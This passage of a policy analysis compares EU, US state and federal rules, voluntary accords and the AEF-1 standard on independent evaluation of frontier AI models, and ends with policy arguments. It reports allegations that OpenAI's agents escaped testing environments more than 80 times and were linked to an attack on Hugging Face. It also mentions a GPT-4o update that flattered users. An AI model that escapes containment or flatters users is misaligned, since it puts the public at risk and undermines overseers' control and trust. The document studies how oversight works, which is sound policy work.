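A developer that voluntarily gives its evaluators more time or a separate boss can later take these away. Since 2025, the European Union and several American states have begun to write some independence into their rules. Most of these rules deal with outside evaluators and catastrophic risks, so they would have done little about the GPT-4o update.

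### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It does not specify whether insiders or outsiders must do the evaluating. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

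The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. According to the European Commission, that chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it might also shape what other countries expect of developers.

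The Code is unusual in covering reporting lines inside the company. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes an arrangement much like the Three Lines Model. The heads of research and product own the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or product development, monitors how the company manages those risks and is responsible for risk assessments. An internal auditor or similar person reports to the board on whether the process is adequate, and a board committee oversees all of it.

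Internal evaluators in such a company would ultimately report to someone outside the training team. However, the arrangement is optional. The Code presumes that a company which adopts it has allocated responsibility properly, but a signatory can try to show this with a different structure. Smaller companies don't have to separate the monitoring role from research, and the monitoring executive may answer to a chief executive who has promised a launch date. Still, a company could not claim the presumption if it relied on its chief science officer to monitor risk. Anthropic gave the job of Responsible Scaling Officer to someone in that position.

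The Code also says that members of evaluation teams, whether internal or external, should have expertise such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. Developers must give these teams adequate access to the model, including its internal workings and a version with few safeguards where appropriate, along with relevant training data and past test results. They must also provide enough computing power to repeat tests.

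Evaluators must also have enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days (four weeks) as an example that suits most risks and methods. By comparison, Apollo Research had twelve days between receiving its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and the model's release. But the four weeks include designing and debugging the tests, and the Code does not specify how much of that time evaluators must spend on the final version.

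A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case for the model's safety must also complete a new assessment before releasing the change. But the developer judges whether a change is large enough to require this, and OpenAI considered the GPT-4o update fairly subtle. Flattery also fits poorly into the four risks that every signatory must examine (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation). Signatories must look for other risks too, including risks to public mental health, so a cautious developer might have found the flattery that way.

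### Outside evaluators under the Code

Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model before launch, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher on the relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, so a more capable flagship should not qualify. The second is for a company that starts looking early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, but cannot appoint anyone qualified. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

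The exception for developers that fail to find a qualified evaluator could become a loophole. Few evaluators have the necessary skills, and those who need confidential information count as qualified only if they agree to protect it. If a developer insisted on very strict confidentiality terms, every evaluator might refuse them. The developer would have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but it could still launch.

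Under the Code, an outside evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions, but it can still charge a fee. Accenture might pass the financial part of the test because so little of its revenue comes from Anthropic, even though its joint business with Anthropic conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. A small non-profit that charged no fees but relied on free computing from the developer could find it harder to pass.

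Neither internal nor external evaluators can veto a launch. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, decides whether the model meets them, and may proceed only if the model does. It must tell the AI Office how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators' findings played a part. The office normally receives this report by launch day, almost entirely without redactions, but does not approve the model beforehand. A developer that ignored its evaluators would have to mislead the office to hide it.

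After launch, signatories to the Code must give some outside evaluators free access to the model. They may not take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow a set of conditions, and they normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The Code protects employees less than evaluators. It lists not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities only as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture. The EU's separate whistleblower directive gives employees firmer rights.

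The experts who led the drafting thought those rights were still too limited for AI and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they also urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and bring its pay and recruitment closer to those of the UK's AI Security Institute. They expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but an office without enough specialists would still have to accept much of what those companies report without checking it.

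### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety rules. It applies in full to companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it reviews risk assessments before a launch, how it uses outside evaluators and how it makes sure staff follow the framework. When it launches a model, the company must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

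A developer could comply with the law while making little use of outside evaluators, as long as it said so. The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, but the developer can change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the dispute was about what OpenAI's own framework required.

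SB 53 does more to protect people who speak up. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that includes many internal evaluators. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

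SB 53's protection for evaluators is limited. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An evaluator who warned that a chatbot flattered its users would probably have to rely on other employment laws. SB 53 also does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those employees may safely tell. Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR, might therefore get little protection from the law for those communications.

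New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It lacks California's protections for employees who assess risks. Neither state requires developers to use an outside evaluator.

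Illinois SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of their catastrophic risk assessments every year from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Someone still has to pay the auditors, so much will depend on how strictly Illinois interprets "financially independent". An annual audit could establish whether a company generally follows its process, but it would come too late for most individual launches. A developer that released a model every two months, for example, would launch about six between audits.

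California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate evaluators. SB 813 lets a state agency designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, with designation set for 2028. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator. Illinois requires an audit but does not name a body to approve auditors. It could fill this gap by accepting only auditors that California has designated.

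Connecticut is instead giving companies an incentive to seek assessment. In a pilot, the state will approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This also gives companies a reason to prefer a lenient assessor.

### The federal bill and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an outside assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the evaluators, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would develop standards for them. The bill had not become law by October, when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the legislation.

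A competing federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license the evaluators and would override some state laws. It would protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Immunity might persuade more organisations to take on risky work, but it would remove the fear of lawsuits, which DeFond and colleagues credited with helping to keep financial auditors honest.

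The White House Accord of September 2026 is much weaker than either proposal. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to adopt internal controls, use an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Listed companies have had similar arrangements since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may still have had some effect, because OpenAI tied its November agreements with outside evaluators to its commitments under the Accord.

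### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written a standard for themselves, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators must at least be able to put their own open-ended queries to the model, and should ideally see its internals. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

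No authority enforces AEF-1, so the only consequence for an evaluation that falls short is that it cannot claim to meet the standard. The standard could still be useful. A developer could promise to call an evaluation independent in a system card only if it met the standard, and readers could check the evaluator's account of its access and time against its list of requirements.

AEF-1 judges one evaluation at a time, so it doesn't cover whether the evaluator will be able to test the next model. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and the three published joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. They found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, comes from public documents, and mostly concerns African languages and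 local uses rather than launches. But evaluators involved in launch decisions can face the same dependence. For example, a developer could give METR everything AEF-1 requires for one model and withdraw its free computing before the next.

### What the rules cover

The table gives the main provisions on each subject, so a dash does not rule out a minor one.

| Instrument | Reporting line | Payment | Access | Authority over the launch | Time | Freedom to report |
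|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act) | Suggests separating risk monitoring from research and product | Outside evaluators must not depend on the developer | Adequate access to the model, data and past results | Developer explains how outside findings affected its decision | Adequate; 20 business days as an example | Limits on blocking outside evaluators; weaker for staff |
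| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer describes its own governance | – | – | Developer describes its own process | – | Protects staff who assess catastrophic risks |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer describes its own governance | – | – | Developer describes its own process | – | – |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2028 and 2029) | – | Evaluators must show independence to be designated | – | – | – | – |
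| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | – | Auditors must be financially independent | – | – | Yearly audit | – |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | – | – | – | – | Assessment every six months | – |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Board committee | – | – | – | – | – |
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | – | – | Open-ended queries at least | – | Enough for a thorough assessment | Evaluators control how they present results |

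The clearest gap is that none of these instruments gives an evaluator the power to stop a launch. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's agreement with state attorneys general, which lets the company's Safety and Security Committee halt a release, but the committee's members are directors, not evaluators.

The instruments also do little to regulate how developers pay their own evaluators. The EU Code includes incentives for unbiased assessment, but again only as an example of good practice. Nothing in the table would stop a developer from paying its evaluators in shares or tying their bonuses to a launch date. No instrument requires a developer to publish its own evaluators' disagreement with a launch, though doing so would take few resources.

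### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under much older kinds of law, claiming that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. The suit concerns who puts safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, but it does not depend on any duty to use independent evaluators.

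The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped from the testing environment. The complaint further accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation.

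According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these self-reported cases are not confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated testing environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

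The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that each of the two named defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a very small amount for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, for example by counting misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and either could cost the company much more.

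The state argues, in part, that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. If that argument succeeds, companies will have to take more care to keep their voluntary promises, including promises about evaluators, but they will also have a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. A law setting minimum terms would avoid that problem, because a company could not escape those terms by promising less.

### Whether the law should require independence

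Critics of compulsory evaluation worry that it will become mere paperwork. New York City's experience with an earlier AI audit requirement supports this concern. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated tools to select staff to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have used such tools, but the law gave employers so much discretion over whether it applied to them that outsiders could not tell. The EU Code creates a similar risk by letting developers judge whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

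A legal duty can also narrow what evaluators look for. If the law covers weapons and cyberattacks, a developer with a limited budget will pay for tests of those risks. Kalkar and colleagues object that the American laws and bills focus on catastrophes and neglect more common harms, and they want evaluators to also examine how businesses use AI. Several of them work for evaluation organisations that would gain from the extra demand, but the GPT-4o update is a good example of the problem they describe.

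Mandatory independent evaluation could also entrench the first few organisations to qualify. Licences, security checks and insurance cost a large firm little but may keep a small one out. Four firms already audit most large listed companies, so regulators struggle to punish one severely without stranding its clients. The pool of qualified AI evaluators is already small and overlaps with developers' own staff and contractors. Kalkar and colleagues warn that people who share the same networks and ideas about risk may examine each other's work less critically. Licensing would not fix this, and might make it worse if existing evaluators wrote the entry requirements.

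The argument for requiring independence by law is that a developer can abandon a voluntary arrangement just when it becomes a burden. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development when safeguards were inadequate, and OpenAI gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised. Both companies could defend their decisions, but neither needed anyone's permission to make them. A law would also help a developer that wanted to be careful, because its rivals would have to spend as long on testing.

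The Gujarat experiment suggests that the terms of an evaluation matter more than whether the law requires it. The state required audits throughout, but the reports became much more accurate only after the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

A law could therefore set those terms and let evaluators choose the tests, which they can update as models change. Illinois could write similar terms into its rules before its first audits are due in about a year.
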